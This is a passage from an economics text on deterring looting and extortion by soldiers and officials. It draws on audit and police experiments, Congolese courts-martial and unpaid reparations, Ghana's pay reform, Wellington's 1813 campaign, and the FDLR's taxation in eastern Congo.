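Officials also adapted by giving more jobs to their relatives, since auditors did not check who had worked on the road. Nearly all the theft had been in the quantities of materials rather than their prices, which are easier to check. Soldiers under inspection might likewise switch from demanding cash to demanding goods or free labor, or move a roadblock to a road that inspectors rarely visit.

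Each audit cost $335, roughly 4 percent of a typical grant, and reduced theft by $468, so the audits were worth the money even without counting the benefits of better roads. Olken also accounted for longer-lasting roads, villagers' time at meetings and the economic cost of raising taxes, and estimated a net benefit of about $245 a village. Auditing a roadblock would probably cost more per dollar saved, because auditors can dig up a road months later but can't reconstruct what soldiers took from a passing truck.

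Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which raised attendance by about 40 percent. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and most of the spending was on materials. Nobody had much to gain individually from asking about materials such as gravel, whereas workers had a personal reason to ask about their wages.

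In other villages people also received anonymous comment forms, and the results depended on who handed them out. When schools did, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, although the estimate is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. When neighborhood heads did, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favorable, apparently because the heads gave the forms to their supporters. A system for complaints about soldiers could easily fail in the same way if local commanders control access to it. Victims may speak more freely to a school, a church or an aid agency if soldiers cannot find out who complained.

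### Decoys and ethics training

Supervisors can also send decoys posing as members of the public when real witnesses are too frightened to report abuse. In *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of five reforms of the state's police. The trial took place in 162 stations between 2006 and 2008, according to *Police Performance and Public Perception in Rajasthan, India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Research staff visited stations and tried to register made-up cases. Officers who knew about the visits had a reason to treat everyone properly, since they couldn't tell which visitors were decoys.

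The decoys and a training program improved police performance. The other three reforms, which limited staff transfers, rotated duties and days off, and involved the community, had no effect. Another version of the study, *Improving police performance in Rajasthan, India*, explains that these three would have reduced middle managers' freedom, and that the police implemented them poorly. Their failure shows that a reform is likely to fail if it relies on the people whose power it reduces, but not that rotation is useless when it is properly implemented.

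The researchers used that lesson in a second experiment, which did not rely on middle managers. They offered officers in the reserve barracks a transfer to a desirable station if they ran drunk-driving checkpoints well. The effect on performance was very large. Good postings can evidently motivate police as well as money can, and commanders in Kinshasa used the same kind of incentive to get more bribes.

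Even a few decoys could make repeated extortion risky. If one in every 100 travelers at a roadblock is a decoy, a soldier who robs 100 people has about a 63 percent chance of robbing at least one decoy. Decoys can also testify without living near the soldiers afterward. But the Rajasthan trial measured how well police served the public, not whether they extorted money, and pretending to be a trader at an armed roadblock is much more dangerous than visiting a police station. Cameras may be safer in some places. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which body-worn cameras reduced excessive force by police in Brazil.

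Their own experiment in Ghana tried to make traffic police in and around the capital, Accra, more honest without watching them more. These officers belong to the same national force that had doubled its salaries in 2010. In 21 of 32 districts, chosen at random, about half of the traffic officers attended two days of training in April and May 2019. They discussed why they had joined the police and what an ideal officer would be like, and did team exercises meant to give them a shared identity as "Agents of Change". They later joined group chats and received certificates and lapel pins at a ceremony.

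The researchers tested the officers' honesty by phone 20 months after the training. Each officer tossed a coin four times and earned 10 cedis for every tail reported, at a time when the average police wage was 12 cedis an hour. Nobody else could see the coin, but honest officers would report two tails on average, so the researchers could detect cheating by a group but not by any one officer. Officers in the districts that received training cheated less than officers elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2024) report that the effect came mainly from officers who said they had joined the police out of a strong wish to serve.

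The training did not clearly make officers more willing to report dishonest colleagues or monitor their subordinates. It therefore probably did little to raise p, and any benefit had to come from officers choosing not to steal.

Its effects on the road were also brief. Only 17 of the 32 districts had usable records. In those, traffic police who had colleagues in the program filed more cases and sent more to court in the first three months, and convictions and fines rose too. They may have been enforcing the law instead of taking bribes, although police can also stop more drivers for bad reasons, as in Kinshasa. After three months the effect faded, apart from some improvement following the award ceremony.

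Harris and colleagues suggest that the training needed regular reinforcement, or that officers' superiors and peers resisted the change. Lower-ranked officers in the districts with training were less likely to be promoted over about two years than those in other districts, which supports the second explanation. Another possible explanation is that drivers began to obey the law, leaving the police with fewer offenses to report. Records of complaints and disciplinary action against officers would help settle the question, but the researchers could not get any. They suspect that the police either don't keep such records or don't have them in a form they can share.

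## Courts-martial and the punishment of looters

A commander can often punish a looter without a trial, by confining the soldier, stopping pay or ordering extra duties. This summary punishment is quick and cheap, but it depends on one officer, who may have shared the loot or may need every soldier for the next battle. It also leaves outsiders little to check. Serious crimes normally go to a court-martial, where a prosecutor has to prove the charge to judges, a lawyer can speak for the accused and a higher court can review the sentence. These safeguards protect innocent soldiers, but they also create many more ways for a prosecution to fail.

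### The Songo Mboyo case

On the night of 21 December 2003, a Congolese army battalion at Songo Mboyo, in the northwest, rebelled against its commanders, accusing them of keeping part of its pay. The soldiers robbed almost every house in two villages and raped 119 women and girls, according to IRIN's *Soldiers jailed for mass rape* (2006). The victims received the last payment more than 14 years after the attack.

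A case starts only if somebody complains, and villagers may not dare to complain to the army that robbed them. In a later appeal before the DRC Military High Court, a man said his family had never sought justice for his father's murder because everybody feared the killer, an army captain who had left to lead an armed group. At Songo Mboyo, the evidence came from UN human rights inspectors, who went to the province in April 2004, four months after the attack, and established what had happened.

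Somebody then has to identify the culprits, and their commanders have to hand them over. Only 12 soldiers stood trial over Songo Mboyo, although a battalion usually has several hundred. After a similar attack in the town of Fizi on New Year's Day 2011, doctors treated 62 women for rape. HeraldNet's *Congo military officer gets 20 years after rape trial* reports that the commander and ten of his men were the only attackers anyone identified.

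The gap was even larger in Mbandaka, a river town where soldiers went on a rampage in July 2005 after finding a colleague dead. The mayor told Reuters that several hundred of them had broken into the armory and started pillaging. *'Pay Back What We Have Lost'* (2013), published by ICTJ, a group that works on justice after conflicts, reports that a military court confirmed the convictions of eight soldiers in 2007. If 300 took part, eight is less than 3 percent of them, although the first trial may have convicted others.

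The military prosecutor must also consider the evidence sufficient. MONUC (2007), the UN mission in Congo at the time, described an incident in which at least five women were allegedly raped, but the prosecutor decided that the evidence could not support rape charges. High rank can protect a suspect from trial entirely, because the judge must be at least as senior as the accused. FIDH's *Verdict issued in the Chebeya-Bazana case* notes that one four-star general was too senior for any military magistrate to try.

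In April 2006 a garrison court sentenced seven of the Songo Mboyo soldiers to life in prison and acquitted the other five. A higher court ruled that the garrison court had no jurisdiction over the area, then reheard the evidence. It gave six soldiers life sentences and acquitted the seventh, according to UN News' *6 Congolese soldiers convicted of mass rape get life sentences, UN reports*, though other accounts count seven convictions. Defense lawyers told the court that the soldiers had rebelled because they had not been paid. A magistrate also opened an investigation into their captain on suspicion of embezzling the battalion's funds.

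Appeals can take far longer than trials. Sowetan's *Jail for Congo soldiers after mass rape* (2011) reports that a court in a nearby town convicted the Fizi commander and eight of his men less than eight weeks after the attack. *Repairing the Past and Safeguarding the Future* (Sindani, 2025), a study of Congolese military judgments, records that the High Military Court did not decide the appeal until July 2020. Congolese prosecutors must appeal every death or life sentence, so the harshest punishments should all get a second hearing.

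The last step is to keep the convicts in prison. On 30 June 2007, about a year after the second Songo Mboyo verdict, three of the soldiers serving life escaped from the military prison in Mbandaka with 21 other inmates. Three men serving 20 years for the Mbandaka rampage escaped the same night. UNHRO, the UN's human rights office in Congo, counted at least 429 escapes from prisons and detention centers in one reporting period, and blamed the poor state of the buildings.

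Each of these steps lowers p further. Suppose half of all victims complain, investigators identify the culprit in 20 percent of those cases, half of the identified soldiers stand trial, courts convict 75 percent of them, and 70 percent of convicts stay in prison. With these invented figures, p is 2.6 percent. Keeping every convict in prison would raise it to only 3.75 percent, while identifying twice as many culprits would raise it to 5.25 percent.

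### Damages the state rarely pays

The judges also held the Congolese state liable for what its soldiers did at Songo Mboyo. Sindani explains that military courts base this liability partly on the principal-agent relationship, in which an employer answers for harm done by people under its authority. In the Fizi case, the judges added that the soldiers had lacked basic military training and proper rotation. If the state had to pay for such failures, the ruler would have a financial reason to prevent looting by soldiers.

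The higher court ordered the government to pay $5,000 to each surviving rape victim, $3,000 to each trader whom the soldiers had looted, and $10,000 to each family that lost a member because of the assault. *L’urgence pour la RDC de solder sa dette envers les victimes* (2020), a report by the legal aid organization Avocats Sans Frontières and two partners, puts the total at $165,317 for 33 claimants, a small number for two looted villages and 119 rape victims. The government paid in two installments, in 2015 and 2018, and officials and intermediaries stole part of the money. The government seems to have paid only because the minister for gender intervened.

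Avocats Sans Frontières collected 52 cases of war crimes and crimes against humanity that Congolese courts decided between 2005 and 2020. Judgments in these cases made the state jointly liable for almost $28 million, owed to more than 3,300 victims, but it apparently paid only in the Songo Mboyo case. By 2013 the victims of the Mbandaka looting had received none of the $126,000 a court had awarded them.

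Congolese law gives victims no way to force the state to pay. Their lawyers have to take each claim through the justice, budget and finance ministries to the central bank. *In DRC, reparations still a dream for victims of mass crimes* reports that a court awarded $50,000 each to seven women whom soldiers had raped at Mulenge in 2009. Their lawyers spent $8,000 completing the procedure, but the government paid nothing. A 2022 law created a national fund for victims, but Sindani found in 2025 that the state still carried out hardly any of these judgments. State liability gives a ruler little reason to restrain soldiers if the ruler can leave the damages unpaid.

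### Flight from battle and crimes against civilians

Congo's military courts became much busier after the government lifted its moratorium on executions in March 2024. *High Risk of Resumption of the Death Penalty* (2024), by PGA, a network of legislators, says Congo's Supreme Defence Council had asked for the change, particularly for people accused of treason at the front. The trials that followed were mostly of soldiers who had run away, some of whom had also looted.

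On Tuesday 2 July 2024 the Congolese army detained 27 soldiers who had abandoned their positions in North Kivu, and said it had found them stealing from shops in the village of Alimbongo. The army set up a tribunal in the village the next day (Kombi, 2024, *Congo soldiers sentenced to death for fleeing battle*, Reuters). It sentenced 25 of them to death for theft, fleeing the enemy and other offenses, and one to ten years in prison. It acquitted the remaining soldier and four soldiers' wives, whom the army had accused of receiving stolen goods. If the tribunal sat for eight hours, it spent about 15 minutes on each defendant, so the trial was nearly as fast as summary punishment, although it was formally a court-martial.

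On 31 December 2024 another tribunal, in the town of Lubero, sentenced 13 soldiers to death on charges including murder, looting and cowardice. Of the other 11 defendants, four got prison terms, six went free and one had to wait for further investigation. An army spokesman called it an "educational trial" to correct indiscipline at the front (Kombi 2025, *Congo sentences 13 soldiers to death in bid to boost discipline*). The prosecutor said the hearings should also help restore trust between the army and the population.

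A mobile court, which holds hearings near the place of the crime, sat in Lubero from 26 June to 8 July 2025, less than ten kilometers from the front. It convicted 24 soldiers and one civilian of rape and murder, including 14 cases of child rape, according to UN Peacekeeping's *24 soldiers convicted for rape and murder*. Two were sentenced to death and the rest to between five and 20 years. Retreating soldiers had looted the town in February, but the UN's account mentions no convictions for looting.

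The trials of 2026 were mainly of soldiers who had fled. In May a court sentenced 58 soldiers to three years each for withdrawing from the front. In October a court in Uvira tried 112 members of one battalion for fleeing the heights above the town and convicted 91, according to The Express Tribune's *DR Congo sentences 27 soldiers to death for 'cowardice'* (2026). In November a court in Walikale convicted 67 soldiers of a regiment that had fled at Ntoto and sentenced 66 of them to death. Bassene (2026), in *Plus de 500 militaires condamnés depuis 2025*, reports that military police had put up a barrier to stop soldiers leaving the front, and that the confrontation ended in a shootout that killed a soldier and a civilian.

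A mobile court in Walikale had also convicted ten soldiers in September. allAfrica's *Dix militaires des FARDC condamnés à Walikale* (2026) reports that the court sentenced two of them to death for murdering a captain, and that the other charges concerned cowardice and lost ammunition. The table shows the trials for which press or UN reports give the charges.

| Trial | Soldiers convicted | Death sentences | Main charges reported |
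|---|---|---|---|
| Alimbongo, July 2024 | 26 | 25 | Flight, disobedience, theft from shops |
| Lubero, December 2024 | 17 | 13 | Murder, looting, cowardice |
| Lubero, June and July 2025 | 24 | 2 | Rape and murder |
| Kisangani, May 2026 | 58 | 0 | Withdrawing from the front |
| Beni, 2026 | 3 | 3 | Desertion, violating orders |
| Walikale, September 2026 | 10 | 2 | Killing a captain, cowardice, lost ammunition |
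| Uvira, October 2026 | 91 | 27 | Cowardice, violating orders |
| Walikale, November 2026 | 67 | 66 | Cowardice, mutiny, disobedience |

About 77 percent of these 296 soldiers were in trials with no reported charge of harming civilians. Another 15 percent were in the two trials that involved both fleeing and looting, and 8 percent were in the trial for rape and murder. The courts were also harsher on soldiers who ran away. Death sentences made up 43 percent of convictions in the trials without charges of harming civilians, compared with 8 percent at the Lubero mobile court, which dealt with child rape.

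Journalists are more likely to report 66 death sentences in a day than a single soldier's conviction for robbery, so these trials are probably not typical of what military courts do. allAfrica's *Over 380 Soldiers Sentenced to Death Over War in East* (2026) gives a wider count of 507 soldiers convicted since the start of 2025 over their conduct in the war against the M23 rebels, including 381 sentenced to death. It says the prosecutions were aimed at soldiers who fled or disobeyed, but it does not list the charges in two 2025 trials, at Bukavu and Musienene, that produced 267 of the death sentences. If those soldiers had also looted during the retreat, harm to civilians would be a much larger part of the total. The count also appears to omit the mobile court at Lubero, since its other figures for 2025 leave no room for that court's 24 convictions.

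Sindani reports that Congolese courts issued 131 judgments on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity between 2004 and 2024, convicting 613 people and acquitting 209. That is about 30 convictions a year, and some of those convicted were rebels or militia leaders. The figures exclude ordinary charges of theft or rape, but Congo has clearly been able to organize mass trials of its own soldiers quickly when their conduct threatens the war effort.

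### Death sentences without executions

In April 2026, more than two years after Congo lifted the moratorium, a study by campaigners against the death penalty found at least 950 people on death row but no officially confirmed executions (Africanews, 2026). The campaigners counted more than 480 death sentences in 2024 and 344 in 2025, up from 122 in 2023. These totals include civilians. In November, two days after the Walikale verdict, The Rio Times' *Congo Court Sentences 66 Soldiers to Death* (2026) noted that no appeals or executions had yet been reported in that case.

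Before 2024 the authorities systematically commuted death sentences to life in prison, according to an earlier report by Africanews. A soldier who knows this may expect a death sentence to mean a long stay in a bad prison, with some chance of escape. Monitors counted 29 deaths in the prisons of Beni and Butembo in the first three months of 2026, according to a report summarized in African Security Network's *Actualités du 24 Avril* (2026). They blamed overcrowding, slow courts and late payment of the prisons' subsidies. The convicts from the Lubero mobile court had gone to the prison in Butembo.

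### Whether trials deter looting

In theory, a ruler gets more deterrence from making punishment more likely than from making it harsher. By the earlier formula, if the loot is worth $5,000, p is 2 percent and the soldier would lose little by being dismissed, the punishment has to be as bad for the soldier as losing $245,000. Doubling p to 4 percent reduces that to $120,000, about half as much.

Doubling a prison sentence usually less than doubles its deterrent effect, because people care less about the distant future. Suppose a soldier minds each year in prison 20 percent less than the year before it. Ten years are then as bad for him as about 4.5 years like the first, and 20 years as bad as about 4.9. The longer sentence takes twice as much prison space but frightens him only about 11 percent more. Execution might frighten soldiers more, but if nobody carries out the death sentences, the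 condemned only serve time in prison.

Convicting innocent soldiers also weakens deterrence. If p is a looter's chance of conviction, q is an innocent soldier's chance, and F is the harm the punishment does to the soldier, then looting adds only (p − q)F to a soldier's expected punishment. If p is 20 percent and q is 5 percent, wrongful convictions remove a quarter of the deterrent. The Uvira court acquitted 21 soldiers for lack of evidence, but the campaigners' study found that Congo's death sentences often followed summary trials, in which defendants frequently had no effective lawyer. Fast mass trials may raise q as well as p.

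Harsh punishment for flight could encourage looting. A soldier who has left the front without permission already risks a death sentence, so robbing a shop on the way home adds little to the danger. At Alimbongo the tribunal gave nearly everyone the same sentence for both offenses together. To deter looting during a retreat, a ruler has to punish soldiers who flee and loot more severely than those who only flee, which might make flight more tempting.

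To show that trials work in practice, researchers would need to compare similar units before and after some of them saw their members punished, much as Ghana's police were compared with its customs officers. Courts tend to go where crimes have been worst, and crime there might have fallen anyway, so it would be best to choose the order of visits at random. The data should come from surveys rather than complaints, because a visiting court may encourage more victims to come forward even as looting declines.

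None of the Congolese trials described here had such a comparison, so there is no controlled evidence that they reduced looting. UN Peacekeeping credits the Lubero mobile court with a deterrent effect, but the only support it gives is a defense lawyer's comments that the hearings had relieved the victims and restored the credibility of justice. The Sierra Leone survey discussed earlier linked discipline within units to less abuse, but it relied on fighters' memories of their units' habits and did not measure the effect of courts.

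The simple before-and-after evidence from Congo is discouraging. Less than two months after the "educational trial" in Lubero, soldiers fleeing the front looted the town. According to allAfrica, the soldiers who fled at Ntoto in October belonged to the same regiment as the 58 sentenced in May 2026, so dozens of the regiment's members had gone to prison only five months earlier. Neither case proves that trials have no effect. The Lubero looters may have come from units that had never heard of the trial, and more soldiers might have looted or fled without the threat of trial. But both cases fit the theory that punishment deters very little when an army is falling apart and soldiers don't expect to be caught.

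Records from an army that executed some condemned soldiers and spared others in similar cases would better test whether harsher punishment deters soldiers. Researchers could compare how many soldiers in each unit committed the same offense afterward. But armies keep better records of desertion than of theft from civilians, because officers discover missing soldiers at roll call and have no similar routine check for stolen property.

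### What a trial costs

A mobile court has to bring judges, prosecutors, lawyers and guards to a place that may be close to the fighting, and house them there for weeks. At Lubero the UN mission provided money, transport and technical help, as well as protection and counseling for victims and witnesses during the two weeks of hearings. The mission's account does not include the cost of this support. Congo's military justice budget would understate the cost of such trials, since the UN paid for part of them.

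The possible savings on wage premiums give a rough idea of how much a ruler could afford to spend. In the earlier example of 100,000 enforcers who expect to serve for 50 months, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 would save $14.4 million a year. If a two-week session cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the savings would pay for 288 sessions a year. The spending is worthwhile only if the sessions raise p that much.

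Prison takes soldiers away from the army for much longer than the trial does. The Uvira court sentenced 54 soldiers to five years each and another ten to six months, a total of 275 years of service, not counting the 27 soldiers it condemned to death. The state also has to guard and feed these prisoners, and the deaths in Beni and Butembo suggest that it often fails to.

Compensation would probably be the largest expense if the Congolese government paid it. So far the government has kept its courts affordable largely by not paying victims. Avocats Sans Frontières found 38 judgments against the state, with damages averaging about $736,000 each. One such judgment could cost more than 14 mobile court sessions at the invented price.

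## What restraint costs a ruler

A ruler who lets soldiers live off the population can pay them nothing, so the cost of restraint includes their ordinary wages as well as any premium for honesty. The table shows the yearly cost for the 100,000 enforcers of the earlier examples, who could earn $100 a month elsewhere and steal $200. p is 0.5 in peacetime, when they expect to serve 50 months, and 0.2 in war, when they expect to serve five. The other figures are invented. Payroll staff cost 2 percent of wages, every 50 enforcers need one inspector paid $300 a month, courts hold 100 sessions a year at $50,000 each, and 1 percent of the force is in prison at $100 a month per prisoner.

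| Yearly cost, millions of dollars | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wages | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| Wage premium | 4.8 | 192.0 |
| Pay administration | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Inspectors | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Courts | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prisons | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 140.7 | 331.6 |

Ordinary wages make up 85 percent of the peacetime bill. In war, the premium costs more than everything else combined. The table leaves out the fighting power a ruler gives up and the risk that the troops rebel, because neither has a listed price.

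### Ghana's wage bill after 2010

Ghana's state wage bill grew by 47 percent between 2011 and 2012, which Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang describe as the fastest growth in Africa. They cite a report that attributes the growth to the new public pay scale, which had doubled police salaries in July 2010. But the police raise accounts for very little of the increase.

The police had about 24,000 staff in 2010, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. *Immigration fire service and prisons to join SSSS* (MyJoyOnline, 2010) reports that officers who had earned as little as 200 cedis a month were now earning as much as 700. If every employee gained 500 cedis a month, the raise cost 144 million cedis a year, or about 5 percent of the 2.9 billion cedis that the government spent on wages in 2009 (Oxford Business Group, *OBG talks to Kwabena Duffuor, Minister of Finance and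 Economic Planning*). Senior officers may have gained more than 500 cedis, but there were fewer of them. The raise was also already in the wage bill for the whole of 2011, so it can't have caused much of the growth from that year to the next.

The increase in 2012 came mostly from other public workers. In October 2011 health workers and some teachers were still waiting to join the new scale, according to Daily Guide (2011). By June 2012, Duffuor said, about 99 percent of public servants had moved to it. Education and health employ 75 to 80 percent of Ghana's civil servants, and the number of public employees did not jump notably around 2012 (Younger and Osei-Assibey, 2017, *Are Ghana’s Public-Sector Employees Overpaid?*). The government was also paying deferred wages, which came to twice the amount in the supplementary budget, and total wage spending reached 8.5 billion cedis against a target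 of 5.6 billion (Peace FM Online, 2013). Wages took 68 percent of tax revenue that year. The IMF (2013) named the wage bill, energy subsidies and interest payments as causes of a budget deficit of about 12 percent of GDP.

The police raise may have had a larger indirect cost by making other workers expect the same. It angered the other security services within weeks, and the government announced that firefighters, immigration officers and prison staff would join the new pay scale by the end of August 2010. Teachers and doctors protested later, when they joined the scale and their pay did not double. A ruler who raises only the enforcers' pay should expect other state workers to demand raises too.

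But Ghana had intended from the start to move everyone to the new scale. Before any police officer had received the raise, Cavalcanti (2009), in *Estimating the fiscal costs of implementing Ghana's single pay spine reform*, forecast that the move would increase the bill for basic pay by almost 50 percent. The police raise might have made the later settlements more generous, but Ghana would probably have faced most of the cost anyway.

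Pay rises are also hard to reverse. Younger and Osei-Assibey report that the wage bill, historically 5 to 6 percent of GDP, jumped to 11 or 12 percent in 2012 and later settled at 8 or 9 percent. In the 2024 budget, wages still took more than a third of expected revenue, according to MyJoyOnline.

The payroll was also hard to run. Duffuor said the first obstacle was finding out how many employees and pensioners the state had. The biometric registration delayed the move to the new pay scale and left the government owing back pay. Asare and Mpere, who studied the reform in 2015, found that some workers disputed their grades and that the commission in charge lacked money and staff.

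Cleaning up the payroll also saved less than the number of suspected ghost workers implied. The press reported about 26,000 of them, but removing them all would have saved only about 3 percent of the 2016 wage bill. Even that figure may be too high, because officials reinstated almost everyone they had removed in one earlier purge. After another purge in 2017, the finance minister had to apologize for cutting off genuine workers, including some of the ministry's own staff. The same mistake with soldiers' pay could lead them to loot.

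### Wellington sends his Spanish troops home

In October 1813 the Duke of Wellington led an army of British, Portuguese and Spanish troops across the Bidassoa, the river between Spain and France. He had ordered them in July to respect French civilians and their property. In the village of Urrugne, some officers watched and did nothing while the troops plundered, burned several houses and got so drunk that the French could easily have captured them.

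French civilians then fled the area around the army. Wellington threatened to send the officers home in disgrace and punished some soldiers who kept plundering, to deter the rest. He also promised the inhabitants, in French and Basque, that his army would respect them and their property. His reasons were largely military. Spanish villagers had spent five years ambushing French troops who robbed them, and he feared that French villagers would do the same to his army.

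The Spanish divisions were the hardest to control. Oman (1930), in *A History of the Peninsular War*, explains that British subsidies to the Spanish government never seemed to reach the front, and that its troops were starving. In two of the Spanish corps, about 7,300 men were in hospital and 17,700 on duty. Wellington had got one of these corps as far as the River Nivelle only by supplying it with large amounts of British food. The Spanish soldiers also had reason to want revenge, because French troops had burned and plundered their villages.

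On 10 November Wellington broke through the French line on the Nivelle. That night General Longa's Spanish troops sacked the small town of Ascain with great cruelty. Two days later Wellington ordered all the Spanish troops back to Spain except one small division under General Morillo. He sent away about 20,000 men who had just fought well, and left at least another 20,000 near the frontier. Together they were nearly as numerous as the field army of his French opponent, Marshal Soult, which had about 50,000 men.

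Wellington explained the decision later that month to Lord Bathurst, the British minister for war. He wrote that if he could pay and feed 20,000 Spanish soldiers, he would take Bayonne, the fortress that blocked his way, and that with 40,000, "I do not know where I should stop." But he could not support them, so they would have to plunder, and "if they plunder they will ruin us all".

He had already told the Spanish general Freire that he did not rely on punishment because a hundred plunderers escaped detection for every one he punished. If he was right, p, the chance of being caught, was about 1 percent, and deterring a $200 theft would take a threatened loss of $19,800, as calculated earlier. He preferred to keep troops under arms so that they had no chance to wander off and steal. He had often done this with his own soldiers and now did it with the Spaniards too. This method works without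 catching anyone, but a commander can't use it for long because the soldiers get no rest.

Near a frontier, a commander who punishes his soldiers also loses some of them to desertion. Oman thinks that some of the British soldiers who deserted that summer had plundered a farm or were in trouble with a sergeant, and crossed over to the French.

The effect of sending the Spaniards away became clear in December, when Wellington had to split his army across the river Nive to close in on Bayonne. Soult attacked the four divisions on the west bank with eight of his own. The four divisions held until Wellington brought two more back across the river, and on 13 December six French divisions attacked the troops who had stayed on the east bank. Wellington won, but Oman thinks that doing without the Spaniards had made his task twice as hard. Even some of the 40,000 missing Spaniards would have made each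 half of the army much safer.

In return, French civilians cooperated with Wellington. He found cash to pay for everything the army requisitioned, although his own soldiers' wages were months late. Peasants sold food at regular markets in the camps, and boat owners in the port of St. Jean de Luz carried army supplies. The town's mayor and leading citizens praised Wellington as a hero, but this is weak evidence because his army occupied the town. Soult's letters are better evidence because he had no reason to flatter the British. He complained that he could get far less out of the countryside than Wellington could, and that people were openly relieved when French troops left.

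Good discipline was probably not the only reason the French did not rise up. They were tired of Napoleon's conscription and taxes. The army had also shown that it would punish resistance, by shipping fourteen peasants to England as prisoners after villagers fired on Portuguese troops. But local militias in the Pyrenees had fought Spanish raiding parties that same autumn, so some people were willing to fight when soldiers came to plunder.

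Spanish villagers bore part of the burden of this policy. Wellington sent two corps back, telling one to live off requisitions in Navarre and the other to look for food in Guipúzcoa and Biscay. The soldiers were as hungry as before, and they were now taking food from people on their own side.

### The risk of mutiny

Soldiers who lose their illegal income may turn their guns on the ruler. South Sudan's campaign against roadblocks soon led to a firefight. In Flanders, the Duke of Alba arrested the ringleaders of a mutiny, and the troops mutinied again the next year. In both cases, the soldiers also had a grievance over unpaid wages. We can't tell from these cases how often discipline leads to rebellion, because historians rarely record armies that quietly accept reform.

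A ruler can try to buy armed men's loyalty instead, but that carries risks. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) examines the Sun City agreement, which ended the Second Congo War by letting armed groups join the national army. The government regained half the country without a rise in violence in the villages that changed hands. But in later years, former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army, some mutinied, and new armed groups appeared. Henn and colleagues suggest that others learned from the deal that rebellion could earn them a government post. This part of their study rests on surveys, interviews and earlier research, which provide weaker evidence than their statistical work.

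Reform can also leave villages unguarded. The Congolese army called its troops in the district of Shabunda back to barracks for several months during the 2011 reorganization that cleared many false names from its payroll. Rebels moved in while the troops were gone.

Even a small risk of losing power can outweigh the benefits of restraint. In the peacetime table, restraint costs about $21 million a year on top of ordinary wages. Suppose it brings in an extra $50 million in taxes, a net gain of $29 million, and the ruler values staying in power at $1 billion. If discipline raises the yearly chance of a successful coup by three percentage points, the expected loss is $30 million, and the ruler is better off letting the soldiers loot and extort.

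Some rulers may not want reform. The Enough Project's *A Criminal State* (2016) argues that theft is central to how the Congolese state works, and that the government therefore resists serious reform of the army and the courts. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a government from one that fears its soldiers, because neither punishes them.

### What a secure hold on territory is worth

Restraint is most profitable for a ruler who expects to be in power next year. The economist Mancur Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit, while a roving bandit takes everything and moves on. In the earlier example, soldiers could take $10 a month from a family or $30 once. If they have a chance h of losing control of the village each month, they can expect to collect for 1/h months. The monthly $10 is then worth more than the single $30 only if h is below one third.

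Henn and colleagues tested this idea on the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group in eastern Congo that grew out of the army and militias behind the 1994 genocide. By 2009 it controlled most of Basile, an area of about 3,100 square kilometers in South Kivu. It collected a tax on each person in 94 percent of its villages there and road tolls in 83 percent, and it ran courts. The average household paid about $65 a year. The FDLR was notorious for its brutality elsewhere, but attacks by any armed group were half as common in these villages as in others.

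In March 2009 the Congolese army and the UN began an operation called Kimia II, sending about 30,000 troops against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The government launched it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so a local rise in violence is unlikely to have prompted it. The FDLR retreated to a nearby forest and by 2011 had lost 90 percent of its villages in Basile. The army left too few soldiers to guard those villages, so the FDLR could still raid them at night, though it could no longer collect taxes there.

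The researchers reconstructed the history of 239 villages from interviews with 1,537 households and with local experts. They compared the change in FDLR attacks in villages the group had controlled with the change elsewhere. Before the operation, the FDLR attacked 7 percent of its villages in a given year. Afterward, the yearly chance of an attack rose by 24 percentage points, and pillage made up about 90 percent of the increase. The effect lasted four or five years, until the army had firmer control and the fighters moved to other provinces.

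Several findings support the view that the fighters were mainly after goods. They used village informants to pick richer households and mostly raided when the army was absent. They did not single out officials, militia members or the chiefs' relatives, as they might have if they had wanted revenge. Other armed groups did not become more violent in the same places. One fighter explained that those who expect to lose a village steal as much as possible first.

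The shorter horizon is not the only possible cause. The operation also took away the FDLR's income, so its fighters may have raided because they were hungry. It could also have weakened the commanders' control. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, checked for a breakdown in control by looking at villages that the FDLR held outside Basile, and found no clear rise in pillage there. That makes a breakdown across the whole organization unlikely, but the units that had lost Basile could still have become harder to control.

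A typical village had paid the FDLR about $17,900 a year in taxes. Afterward it paid about $10,600 in informal taxes to officers of the Congolese state. The yearly chance of a pillage also rose by 22 percentage points, and because the average pillage took goods worth about $5,500, this added roughly $1,200 to a village's expected yearly losses. By this estimate, villagers lost about a third less money than before, but they suffered much more violence. The yearly chance of a kidnapping in a village rose by 24 percentage points, and the chance of a rape rose by 18.

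These amounts are uncertain. The 2021 version counted only the tax on each person, which it put at about $500 a village, and estimated that pillage brought in about $800 in 2011, more than the tax had. Both versions report a rise in attacks, which is a stronger result than the amounts.

The FDLR was a rebel leadership with its own enforcers, so it counts as a ruler here, and its tax income gives an idea of what restraint was worth to it. A government that expects to fall soon is in much the same position as the FDLR after 2009. Suppose restraint costs $21 million a year, traders take a year to return to the roads, and they then pay an extra $30 million a year in taxes. After three years the ruler has spent $63 million and collected $60 million. A ruler who does not expect to last that long saves money by letting the soldiers steal.

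### When tolerating theft pays

A ruler with only $50 million a year can restrain about 35,000 of the 100,000 enforcers at the peacetime prices in the table. The ruler could pay those and dismiss the rest, or keep all 100,000 and let them live by looting and extortion. Wellington chose the smaller force, but he could send the other soldiers to a different country, where somebody else had to deal with them. A government that dismisses 65,000 armed men at home may soon have to fight them itself.

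A ruler can also reward officials without openly raising their pay. Fan, Lin and Treisman (2010) argue in *Embezzlement Versus Bribery* that a ruler may deliberately let officials steal some public money so that they have more to lose if they are caught taking bribes. The stolen money then works like an efficiency wage. This suits a ruler who can't pay officials well because the public would object, as Ghana's teachers and doctors did.

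In their model, the ruler prefers embezzlement to bribery because bribes do more damage to business. Each firm's profit before paying anyone is between 0 and 1, with all values equally common. A firm opens only if its profit is larger than the tax t plus the bribe b, so the share of firms that open is 1 − t − b. Embezzlement takes money that firms have already paid in tax, so it closes no firms.

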